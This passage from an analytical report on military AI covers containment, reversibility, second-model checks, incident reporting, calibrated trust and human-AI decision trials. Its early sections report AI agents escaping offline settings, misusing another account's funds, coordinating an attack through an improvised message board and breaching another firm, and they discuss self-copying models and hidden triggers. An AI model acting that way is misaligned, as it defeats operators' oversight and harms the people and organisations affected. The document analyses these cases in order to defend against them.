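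Staff also need to act quickly when a barrier fails. On 20 September an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be offline reached a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the company did not stop the training run until about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. At the rate claimed for Maven, a targeting system would produce 2,500 recommendations in that time. Classified networks are cut off from the internet, but that does little to stop an agent from misusing the secrets they hold.

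### Actions that staff can undo

If staff can reverse an action, they can correct it even when nobody foresaw what would go wrong. An agent might place supply orders that take effect after an hour, or edit a copy of a database for a person to check and approve. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes the Australian-led guidance's conclusion that organisations should put "resilience, reversibility, and risk containment" ahead of efficiency.

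Some actions cannot be undone, such as a strike or the leak of a secret. CNAS adds the case of a model that copies itself to outside computers, where its operators can no longer switch it off. Staff must also notice a reversible mistake in time to undo it. OpenAI took three months to find the June incident in which its model used another account's funds. If a mistake in a supply system went unnoticed for that long, the lorries would have arrived well before anyone could recall them.

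### A second model as a check

CNAS recommends that agencies with sensitive uses consider buying from at least two independent developers. If one model family dominated, a flaw in it could affect every headquarters at once. An agency with two models can also use one to check the other's answers, provided that the checking model is about as capable and is independent of the other.

It is difficult to make two models fail independently. Suppose each misses 10 percent of hidden launchers. If their misses are unrelated, only 1 percent of launchers get past both. But if half of each model's misses involve a type of netting that was missing from both developers' training images, both models miss those same launchers, and slightly over 5 percent get past both. Adding the second model then cuts misses by about half, rather than by the nine-tenths the staff expected.

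Models from different companies learn from much of the same public text. CNAS cites evidence that stories about rogue computers in this text contribute to misaligned behaviour, which would affect every developer that trains on them. CNAS gives no figure for how often models share an error. In the AI Security Institute's 122 runs, agents from two companies went beyond their instructions, although one company's did so far more than the other's.

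The second model should work from the original reports and images. If it reads only the first model's summary, it may accept an invented fact and build on it, which the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call a cascading failure. Operators should also prevent the two models from communicating, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated through a message board they had improvised.

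### Outside evaluators and incident reports

Developers have reasons to like their own results, and different evaluators find different problems. CNAS wants agencies to commission exercises that assume the model is already working against the agency. A team of specialists gets the model's permissions, such as access to email or code, and tries to cause harm without being detected. The exercise tests the barriers and the people watching them, so the model's ability to recognise a test doesn't matter, but the specialists must be as inventive as the model. To address hidden triggers, CNAS also wants developers to use cryptographic methods to prove what went into a model's training without revealing trade secrets.

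Outside evaluators can also make mistakes. Meta said its model breached another firm using internet access it got through a misconfiguration by Irregular, an independent testing company.

Incident reports record failures that existing safeguards missed, so that other units can learn about them. The NIST, NSA and CISA guidance defines a control incident as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that breach the limits its operators set, and also covers near-misses. Eurasia Review's article argues that reports should record the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, the steps taken to contain the incident and its effects, so that organisations can compare them.

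The definition leaves out some cases that matter to armed forces. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, it treats an agent that an attacker has hijacked, or built with a hidden trigger, as following instructions. A soldier who sees an agent opening the wrong files can't tell at first whether an enemy is responsible, so a military scheme would have to collect incidents whether or not an attacker caused them. Reporting the new category of incident is also voluntary, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, and units may keep quiet about a flaw that an enemy could use.

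Reports help only if somebody acts on them. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) borrows the warning levels that intelligence agencies use for military threats. Isolated incidents in deployed systems count as level 2, while widespread incidents, evidence of deliberate concealment and measurable harm count as level 4. The scale describes AI in general, so a commander would need a separate one for each system, with an agreed response at each level.

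### When the only output is advice

Most of these protections suit agents that take actions, and they help less with software that only ranks targets. A program that can only read images and runs on a sealed network can still leave the most important site off its list. The harm comes through the people who use the list, and because the program stayed within its permissions and its network, there is no incident to report.

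A simple check is to look at what the program rejected. In the earlier example, the program showed analysts 20 of 400 sites and dropped the other 380. Suppose 19 of the 380 should have been shown. If analysts examine 20 of the rejected sites at random, they have about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one of the 19. If they do this with a fresh list on each of five days, and the program wrongly rejects the same share of sites each day, the chance is over 99 percent. Analysts can do this without a theory of why the program might fail, but they need to be able to recognise a wrongly rejected site without its help. They would also probably miss a hidden trigger that an enemy uses only once.

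## When is an operator right to trust the system?

Sampling the rejected sites works only while analysts suspect that the program could be wrong. After a month of good lists, they may stop suspecting this, and the daily check may become cursory. When software only advises, a lot depends on how much people trust it and whether they have good reason to.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

In a note, *From Reliability to Fit* distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property of the thing trusted. A launcher-recognition program is trustworthy if it is accurate, resists tampering and works in bad weather, whatever its users think of it. Users may trust a bad program because its screen looks professional, or distrust a good one because the last one failed.

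An operator can rely on a system without trusting it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) uses "reliance" for acting on advice and "trust" for a willingness to be vulnerable to the adviser. An analyst with 72 seconds for each target may distrust a program and follow its advice anyway, because checking would take ten minutes.

Asking soldiers whether they trust a system can also mix up several questions. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, draws on research by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who found that when people say they trust something, they may mean it is capable, reliable, sincere or ethical. A targeting system could hit enemy vehicles reliably while taking no account of civilians nearby. A unit fighting another army might call it trustworthy, while a peacekeeping force might not.

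Trust is calibrated when operators rely on a system as much as its reliability in the case at hand warrants. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) quotes a definition that a trainer could test, under which reliance is appropriate when people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. The hypothetical analysts who accepted every answer about hidden launchers did not have calibrated trust, and they did well only because camouflage was rare.

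### When 90 percent means 70

A confidence score is calibrated if, among all the outputs marked 90 percent, nine in ten are right. Suppose a vehicle-recognition program met that standard where its developers tested it, and a force then takes it to a new theatre. Staff there check 200 outputs marked 90 percent against reports from the ground and find that 140 were right. The error rate for these outputs has tripled, from 10 percent to about 30, but the program still marks them 90 percent.

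The operator should start by reading "90" as "70". Whether 70 percent is good enough depends on what the operator wants to do with the output. If acting on a wrong output does *c* times as much harm as ignoring a right one, acting makes sense only when the chance *p* of being right satisfies

*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*)

Suppose a commander considers a wrong strike four times as bad as a missed launcher. A strike then requires at least an 80 percent chance that the target is a launcher, which 90 percent would meet but 70 percent does not. If a wasted drone flight is only a quarter as bad as a missed launcher, the threshold for sending a drone is 20 percent. So the operator should keep using the outputs to decide where to send drones, but stop treating them as sufficient support for a strike. No commander can say exactly how bad a wrong strike is, and the law sets limits that apply whatever the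 ratio. But the calculation shows why the same score can justify sending a drone and not justify a strike.

The staff should then look for a pattern in the errors. Suppose 100 of the outputs came from open ground, where 90 were right, and 100 came from towns, where 50 were right. An operator who assumes that every output is 70 percent likely to be right will trust the program too little on open ground and too much in towns. It would be better to keep relying on the program on open ground and to treat its outputs in towns as little better than a coin toss.

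A force can notice that something is wrong with far fewer than 200 checks. If a score of 90 percent were still accurate, the program would make six or more errors in 20 outputs only about 1 percent of the time. A single error means much less, since a program that is right 90 percent of the time still has a 65 percent chance of making at least one mistake in ten outputs. In the opinion piece *Military AI*, Oktenli warns that people sometimes switch a system off after one visible error. All of this depends on feedback, because an operator who never learns whether the vehicle was a launcher can't calibrate their trust, however long they use the program.

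Oktenli would put more of the burden on designers. Each score would have to come with the conditions in which it is valid and a statement of whether the present case meets them. If the case does not, the system's authority to act would shrink automatically. A force could write these requirements into a contract. But the software would have to detect unfamiliar conditions, which Larwood and colleagues admit is hard.

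Even an accurate confidence level can mislead if designers and users interpret it differently. In an example from Small Wars Journal's *Rethinking Artificial Intelligence at the Strategic Frontier* (2026), 90 percent confidence that a bag is safe might seem too low to an airport security officer, while 90 percent confidence in a diagnosis might seem implausibly high to a clinician.

### Should operators define trustworthiness?

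Engineers, lawyers and soldiers look for different things in a system. In the War on the Rocks commentary *Warfighters, Not Engineers, Decide What AI Can Be Trusted*, Plummer (2025) argues that the decisive say should go to soldiers, who must choose under fire between a new tool and a laminated checklist. If engineers define trustworthiness, he expects the Pentagon to invest in laboratory testing and protection against tampering, and to get secure systems that are brittle in the field. If lawyers and officials define it, he expects rules that make it easier to assign blame.

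He proposes to judge a system by practical questions:

- Does it work when communications are poor or keep dropping out?
- Does it reduce the mental load on its users, or add to it?
- Can a command post connect it to its other systems without an engineer?
- When it fails, does it fail gracefully or catastrophically?

Plummer wants Congress to make an operator trust assessment a formal step before production. He also wants the chief digital and AI officer to report directly to the secretary of defence, with the power to settle disputes over the competing definitions and to hold back programmes that operators do not yet trust.

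Researchers often can't answer these questions in a laboratory. In a trial, evaluators could cut a unit's data link halfway through an exercise and record what the staff can still do. Operators' confidence in a system, like their adoption of it, is weaker evidence than the answers to these questions, because operators can trust and adopt a program that is fast and easy to use but wrong.

Engineers can also reply that operators cannot see poisoned training data or rare faults. Suppose a soldier uses a program 50 times a day for 60 days, and it has a dangerous fault that appears on average once in 10,000 uses. The fault has only about a 26 percent chance of appearing at least once in those 3,000 uses, and the soldier may not recognise it if it does.

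Operators should therefore be able to reject a system, but their approval should not be enough to admit it. If they say that a tool overloads them, that is strong evidence against it, but their liking it is little evidence that nobody has tampered with it. Plummer partly allows for this, because he would weigh the operators' assessment alongside cyber security and operational testing.

Wood makes a more philosophical case for the operator by comparing opaque AI systems to military dogs. A handler can't see into a dog's mind, but learns from long familiarity when it is likely to misbehave, and remains responsible for letting it off the leash. On this view, trust doesn't require transparency, and a tank commander who senses a problem with the vehicle may know something its designers don't. The comparison is useful for training because it suggests keeping the same people with the same system.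 It works less well after a software update, which can change a model's behaviour overnight, so that what the operator has learned about the system may no longer apply.

### Reliability and fit

Calibration requires outputs that someone can eventually judge right or wrong. Anthony Pfaff's *From Reliability to Fit* argues that plans, predictions and assessments of enemy intent often can't be judged this way. It borrows a distinction from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King between puzzles and mysteries. A puzzle, such as whether a vehicle is a launcher, has a right answer that more data can help find, while a mystery, such as how best to respond to an enemy who has not yet decided what to do, has no objectively correct answer. A plan's outcome doesn't show whether the plan was good, because the best one available can fail and a bad one can succeed by luck.

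Pfaff would therefore ask whether the people, software, data and procedures, working together, fit the environment. He divides fit into three parts. Representation is whether staff can see what matters in a form they understand without too much effort. Inference is whether people and machines produce plausible explanations that suit the context. Adaptation is whether those explanations lead to timely decisions, and whether the results change how staff see the situation next time.

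Suppose a planning tool keeps predicting an attack along the main road while enemy engineers spend three nights preparing a river crossing further north. Each prediction sounds plausible, and the model may have an excellent test record. But the predictions fit the situation poorly, because reports about the river never reach the model and nobody has asked why its predictions have stopped changing. Pfaff wants staff to look for this kind of drift in every decision cycle.

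This describes what commanders need better than a model's accuracy score does, but it is difficult to turn into a condition for letting a system into decisions. Pfaff doesn't say how good the fit must be, and the staff judging it may already believe a false picture. He may also give up on reliability too soon. One forecast of a 70 percent chance of attack can't be proved wrong, but if only 40 attacks follow 100 such forecasts, the model's estimates are too high. Plans are harder to score, since nobody learns how the rejected ones would have gone.

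Zerilli and colleagues claim that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, which is another reason to judge people and software together. Suppose a program gets ten outputs in 100 wrong, and wary analysts catch eight of the errors, so two get through. A better version gets only four wrong, but the analysts have relaxed and catch just one, so three get through.

Greater reliability increases the danger only if operators' attention falls faster than the error rate, or if the remaining errors are much worse. If a program made only one error in 100 outputs, no more than one could get through even if nobody checked anything. To keep analysts attentive, a force could plant known errors among the outputs and tell analysts which ones they missed. This would make more sense than keeping an inferior system to hold their attention.

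### Do explanations help?

An experiment led by the US Army Research Laboratory gives little support to many designers' hope that a system's explanations will help people decide when to trust its answers. The researchers recruited 320 people online and asked them to judge whether a person earned more than a certain amount or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from the language model GPT-4o, and three-quarters also saw the model's explanation.

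*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports that people followed an AI prediction more often when they saw a neutrally worded explanation, but were no more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggested that much of the extra agreement came when the prediction was wrong. The most persuasive explanations also made people slower.

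*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies, and explanations did better in one of them. In the first study, 27 people solved visual pattern puzzles. Their accuracy rose from 37 to 50 percent when they saw the AI's answer. Then seeing an explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy. The other two studies compared groups of 20 people, using an AI that was right 60 percent of the time.

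| Task | What people saw besides the AI's answer | Accepted correct answers | Corrected wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | Explanation by a language model | 84% | 16% |
| Visual puzzles | Probability of each option | 76% | 38% |
| Verbal logic | Nothing | 63% | 28% |
| Verbal logic | Explanation by a language model | 89% | 48% |
| Verbal logic | Explanation by an expert | 68% | 36% |
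| Verbal logic | Probability of each option | 55% | 35% |

The differences on the visual puzzles could be due to chance. On verbal logic, the language model's explanations clearly helped, and the group that received them was the only one to do better than the AI alone. Even so, its members left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

The difference probably arises because readers can check a verbal argument line by line but cannot easily compare a fluent account of a visual pattern with the picture. Consistent with this, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching between answers by 12 percent in question-answering tasks. Similarly, "the vehicle has four axles and a raised tube" is more useful to an image analyst than "the site resembles known launch positions", because the analyst can check the image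 for those features.

Operators must also check the evidence behind a recommendation. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026) found that participants who trusted the AI more used the underlying evidence less. One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". The correlation was modest, and it doesn't show which caused the other. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) recommends forcing users to engage, for instance by asking them why a recommendation might be wrong before they can accept it. A targeting cell may not have time for this.

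None of these experiments tested soldiers under fire or over months of using a system. But they do show that a force can't assume its operators' trust is calibrated just because the system explains its outputs. A force that wants to rely on explanations should test whether its own staff reject more wrong outputs when they see them explained.

### Advice a commander cannot follow

If commanders must understand every recommendation before they act on it, they could also miss good advice. In *Alien Oracles*, Hill and Blair (2025) recall that in 1863 General Ulysses Grant planned to cut loose from his supply lines and attack Vicksburg from the rear. His subordinate William Sherman expected disaster but did his part, and the city fell. Hill and Blair expect advanced AI to produce plans that look just as reckless, and argue that the more creative a plan is, the harder it will be for people to understand.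 Waiting for an explanation might not help, because the reasons a model gives can be made up. The delay may also lead to defeat by an enemy who acts sooner.

Their alternative borrows from the artillery, which fires only when independent calculations of the aim agree. Several independently developed AI systems would work on the same problem. If their answers agreed, the recommendation would go to the commander, and if they disagreed, people would investigate.

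The proposal makes sense for questions with a definite answer, such as where a shell will land. It is less suited to the case that motivates it, a brilliant plan whose reasoning people can't follow. If one system finds such a plan and the others miss it, the systems will disagree, and the decision goes back to those same people. Agreement is also weak evidence that an answer is right if the systems learned from the same data and make the same errors.

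People can be more willing to follow advice when its sources agree, even if agreement does not make the advice more likely to be right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) gave 240 people AI advice on used-car prices that combined an assessment of photographs with one of written specifications. They chose the cars so that the advice was right 75 percent of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed. People followed the advice more when they could see that the assessments agreed, but seeing them disagree did not change what people did.

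Sherman had good reason to follow a plan he disliked, because he knew Grant and trusted his judgement. Hill and Blair also cite game-playing programs, which make baffling moves that win. Those programs have track records from games with fixed rules and a clear winner. A campaign-planning model has no comparable record, and results from simulated wars are only as reliable as the assumptions behind them.

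A commander might reasonably accept a plan without knowing how the system found it, provided staff can check what the plan depends on. Suppose a system proposes crossing a river at a place nobody had considered. Engineers can measure the depth, logisticians can calculate the fuel and scouts can look at the far bank. If the plan works only if the enemy panics, staff can check much less, and the commander needs either a strong record of such predictions or a way to call the operation off.

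### Passing a model's doubts up the chain

In intelligence work, the person who decides may never see the system. A minister reads an assessment by an analyst, who may have used a model's output along with intercepts, agents' reports and public sources. If the analyst leaves out the model's uncertainty, the minister can't recover it from the assessment.

*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), an Alan Turing Institute study, examined how British analysts should handle this. The Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, commissioned the study. The researchers held interviews and focus groups with 30 people and ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials responded to invented outputs from a classifier in a scenario about election security.

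The officials questioned the AI-based intelligence much harder than they usually question other sources. They trusted AI more to spot events than to identify causes, and wanted confirmation from sources that people could interpret. Officials with technical knowledge led the discussion, which shut others out of parts of it. One official admitted knowing too little about AI to feel able to decide anything.

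Hughes and colleagues propose simplifying the uncertainty in stages. The analyst first reduces technical measures, such as error rates and the origin of the training data, to how accurate the model is and how consistent it has been in the past. The analyst then combines these two into one statistical confidence rating, which helps determine the wording of the assessment. The main text stays readable for anyone, while technical annexes are available on request and experts offer short briefings before major decisions.

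British assessments use a Probability Yardstick, on which "highly likely" means roughly 80 to 90 percent and "likely" roughly 55 to 75. In the vehicle-recognition example, an analyst who copies the program's score would write "highly likely", but the record in the new theatre supports only "likely". A separate confidence rating conveys how sound the basis for the judgement is. With 140 correct outputs out of 200, the true rate is probably between about 63 and 76 percent. With seven correct out of ten, the estimate is still 70 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40 to 90, so the analyst should give the judgement a lower confidence rating.

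A single rating is practical for a busy minister, but it can hide the reason for the doubt. A model that is mediocre everywhere and a good one working in an unfamiliar region might get the same rating. In the second case, the minister might sensibly wait a day for a report from someone who knows the region. One plain sentence in the main text could give the reason for the doubt.

Hughes and colleagues expect officials to demand less assurance as AI becomes familiar, and suggest that the briefings may eventually become unnecessary. That would be a mistake if only familiarity had changed, because officials would trust the models more even though the models were no more trustworthy.

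The later experiment on car prices is also a reason for caution about giving officials the confirmation they want. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, and explaining what the conflict means for the system's reliability. An analyst who writes that imagery and intercepts agree should likewise say how often such agreement has proved right, and whether the model had already used the intercepts to reach its conclusion, in which case they do not count as a second source.

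## Does AI support improve human judgement or weaken it?

A commander who gets advice with an accurate confidence rating can still decide worse than one who never saw the advice. To find out whether a tool helps, a force has to score the decisions that people alone, the system alone, and people with the system make on the same cases. Most published experiments leave out the system alone, so readers can't tell whether the person's review improved on the system's decisions.

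### Three scores from the same cases

Suppose a program labels 100 vehicles and gets 90 right. An analyst reviews every label, corrects five of the ten errors, and changes ten correct labels to wrong ones, leaving 85 correct. If the analyst would have got 75 right alone, a trial that compared only people with and without the program would show a gain of ten. That gain is real, but the force would have had five more correct labels if it had used the program's output unchanged.

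Review raises the score only when corrections outnumber spoiled answers. If the system is right in a share *a* of cases, and the reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors and spoils a share *s* of its right answers, the pair's accuracy is

*a* + *c*(1 − *a*) − *sa*

This is higher than *a* only if *c*/*s* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). With a system that is right 90 percent of the time, the reviewer has to be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one. The analyst in the example overturned 50 percent of the wrong answers and 11 percent of the right ones, a ratio of 4.5. A ratio of 2.4 would be enough for a system that is right 70 percent of the time, but at 99 percent the ratio has to be over 99. So the more accurate the system is, the better its reviewers have to be at telling wrong answers from right ones to avoid lowering accuracy.

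The sum gives every mistake the same weight, but a commander might consider a wrong strike four times as bad as a missed launcher. If the five corrected errors were buses labelled as launchers, and the ten spoiled answers were launchers that the analyst dismissed as lorries, that commander would value the corrections at 20 and the spoiled answers at ten. The commander would then want the review even though it lowered the score.

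Nobody can judge the same picture afresh twice, so testers would have to give each analyst different cases with and without the tool. Half the analysts could use the tool on cases 1 to 50 and work without it on cases 51 to 100, while the other half did the reverse. The trial should also match the pace of the real job, so if a unit will have 72 seconds for each target, analysts should get 72 seconds for each case.

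Testers also need to plant errors, because a good program makes few by itself. An analyst who catches five errors out of ten could have a true catch rate of about 20 to 80 percent. Catching 100 out of 200 would narrow that range to roughly 43 to 57 percent. But if testers plant too many errors at once, analysts will become more alert than they would be in service, so it makes sense to spread the errors over weeks.

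Evaluators can check later whether users have lost skill by testing them with the tool switched off. They also need to test a group that never had the tool, because scores can fall for other reasons, such as harder cases.

### What two large reviews found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest collection of three-way comparisons from before the spread of chatbots. This meta-analysis pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The participants included doctors, students and people doing paid tasks online. To compare such different work, the paper uses Hedges' *g*, which expresses the gap between two average scores in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely scores spread.

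People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would outscore about 74 percent of people working without it. But people with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (0.07 to 0.39).

Much depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both, by 0.46, when people were better, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same screen layout and an equally accurate AI for two tasks.

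| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI | Effect of adding people to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | 4 more answers in 100 spoiled than corrected |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% | 17 more answers in 100 corrected than spoiled |

The researchers suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the machine. This is a plausible guess, but they made it after seeing the results. If they are right, that is a problem for targeting, because a force has most reason to buy a program that is better than its analysts, and human review reduced accuracy most in those cases.

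The results also depended on the kind of task. When people chose between fixed options, such as launcher or lorry, the combination did worse than the better performer by 0.27. It did better by 0.19 when they created something open-ended, such as a staff plan, but that result could be due to chance.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. The same team has since built a meta-analysis that updates itself and covers only generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. AI agents search for papers, read them and extract the numbers. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes the version dated 26 October 2026, which held 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations (0.45 to 0.61) but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). The shortfall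 is not clearly bigger than in the earlier review, since the ranges for the two estimates overlap.

Only 171 of the 1,955 results, about 9 percent, came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The finding about the shortfall rests on these results, which may not be typical of the rest. The two reviews also have different findings on explanations. In the earlier one, neither explanations nor confidence levels made a significant difference. In the newer one, AI support improved people's performance over working alone by more when the AI gave explanations, but the researchers can't rule out that other differences between the experiments caused this.

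In the newer review, researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so the agents may have made errors that nobody caught. Results also varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor forecast for any particular tool. A force can treat the average as a reason to run its own trial, but it still needs the trial.

If a person and a machine together do worse than the machine alone, should the force remove the person? The Navy already does roughly this when F/A-18s launch by catapult. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) explains that pilots keep their hands off the control stick during the launch, because the flight computer sets the angle better than they can and a manual correction makes a crash more likely. According to the flight manual, "the pilot should attempt to remain out of the loop" while watching closely.

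But a catapult launch is much the same every time, and no enemy is trying to disguise it. In targeting, a person may also be involved for reasons that an accuracy score doesn't measure, such as legal responsibility or the chance of stopping a rare disaster. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that people alone are the right comparison where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. On that comparison, AI support usually helps. The shortfall against the AI alone still matters, because it means a force can't count a human reviewer as a safeguard until it has measured how often the reviewer corrects the AI's errors and how often the reviewer overrules it when it is right.

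### Who follows wrong advice?

The reviews cover every kind of work, and few of their participants did military tasks. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, on a military task. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the recommendation was right.

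People who knew least about AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate rose to 25 percent for people with a moderate background and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. The switching rate was also about 3.5 percentage points higher in the harder rounds.

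The differences are modest, and they measure reliance. Someone who switches to a correct answer has used the tool well, so a high switching rate alone is not a sign of automation bias.

A newer experiment measured responses to right and wrong AI advice separately. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to work out the answer, cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the comparison group.

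Those percentages count every trial with AI advice, including the half or so in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, it misled cadets in an estimated 8 percent or so of trials and the public in about 18 percent, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. The cadets were therefore less than half as likely to be misled.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected right advice in 44.4 percent of trials and the public in 45.1 percent, and conclude that both groups were far more likely to ignore good advice than to accept bad advice. This conclusion looks doubtful. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, the cadets should have had about 524 trials with AI advice. The percentages are based on 516, nearly all of these, so they seem to include trials in which the AI simply agreed with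 the cadet. A cadet who started with the right answer and kept it would then count as having rejected right advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the aid was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. This shows that cadets listen to claims about testing. Kahn and colleagues take it as a sign of calibrated trust, but the description had no connection with whether the advice was right, because the researchers had randomised both. Listening to such claims helps only if they are true, and it would have hurt the cadets with the Air Force targeting algorithm, whose estimate of its own success rate was far too high.

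The experiment can't show that military training made the difference. Cadets were already much better at the task, scoring 77 percent in the practice rounds against the public's 52 percent, though the gap in automation bias remained after the researchers adjusted for this. The public also answered in 2022, three years before the cadets, and had less exposure to AI. The experiment tested only whether people accept a wrong recommendation, not whether they overlook something the AI misses, such as a vehicle that a program fails to mark.

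### The Air Force's planning trials

The US Air Force has tested AI planning tools with serving personnel in a series of experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. The participants are mostly battle managers, who direct aircraft and match weapons to targets. Software companies build tools for one part of that job, in as little as two weeks, and the Air Force compares the results with what crews produce without the tools. The main output is a course of action, a plan for which aircraft, weapons, routes and support to use.

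| Trial | People | AI tools | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 (2025) | Worked with and without tools | Helped crews produce three times as many valid solutions | Machine errors "on par" with human errors |
| DASH 2 (2025) | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Officially on par with people, but not every plan was viable |
| DASH 3 (2025) | About 19 minutes, 48% of plans viable | Under a minute, 97% of plans viable for the best tool | No hallucinations observed |

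Breaking Defense took the first trial's results from an Air Force press release, which called them an initial analysis. Accounts of the second trial differ. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software was as accurate as humans. But Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that the AI's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable" and that the errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather.

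Both accounts could be true, since people also write plans with mistakes in them. But the same error rate has different consequences at different volumes. According to the Department of War, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 for each problem. It also mentions a case in which 70 percent of a tool's recommendations were valid, and estimates that one change to the algorithm would have raised this to over 90 percent. At 70 percent, 90 of the 300 solutions would be invalid. An officer needs only one good plan, so the result depends on whether the officer, or the tool's own ranking, picks one of the other 210, which the average for all 300 doesn't measure.

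The third trial took place in September 2025 with American, Canadian and British personnel. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97 percent of the best AI tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of the plans people made.

Colonel John Ohlund, who runs the programme, listed several caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, and put them under stress. Crews worked with unclassified approximations of the data they normally use. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone got about 20 pages of reading beforehand, which people, unlike the software, tended to forget under pressure.

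The company behind the best tool had also cleaned up the spreadsheets and rewritten the briefing so that its software could process them. A headquarters in a fast-moving war might not have anyone free to do that. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in producing a plan that a force can carry out.

The comparison also sets the best of several tools against the typical human plan. A fairer test would pick the best tool on one set of problems and score it on another, because the winner of any contest has usually had some luck. But luck alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 49 percentage points, and the trial is good evidence that software can plan better than people on unfamiliar problems when someone has prepared the data well.

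The result is much weaker evidence about human judgement with AI support, because Henley gives no score for people who used the tools. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the participants, described some outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a foundation to build on. A test comparing people alone, the machine alone and people using the machine would measure whether crews improved the plans by building on them. If 97 percent of the machine's plans are valid, editing increases that share only if the editor is more than 32 times as likely to repair a bad plan as to spoil a good one. That seems difficult for people whose own plans were valid less than half the time, though spotting a flaw in a plan may be easier than writing a plan.

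The Air Force did the measuring itself. Its 711th Human Performance Wing, a research unit, collected data on operators' performance and workload in the second trial and was a partner in the third. The unit is qualified for this work, but it belongs to the service that wants the tools. Henley, who writes for Air Force public affairs, calls the results initial and doesn't say how many plans were scored or who judged them viable. Both could change what 97 percent means. If a tool produced only 30 plans, one failure would give that figure.

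After a larger trial in May 2026, Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the analysis was still under way but that early trends showed much faster decisions. In July the 711th helped study operators' workload in another DASH trial, according to ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*. A lighter workload would help a tired crew and might lead to better decisions, but testers would have to score the decisions to find out.

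### What people can do with the tool switched off

Vaccaro and colleagues caution that their newer review does not establish how working with AI affects learning or skill retention, and the DASH trials were too short to show this.

Some evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI. The software marks suspected growths on live video of the bowel, much as Maven's image recognition draws boxes round suspected targets. Before the centres introduced it, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of patients. In the months afterwards, they found adenomas in 22.4 percent of patients they examined without the software.

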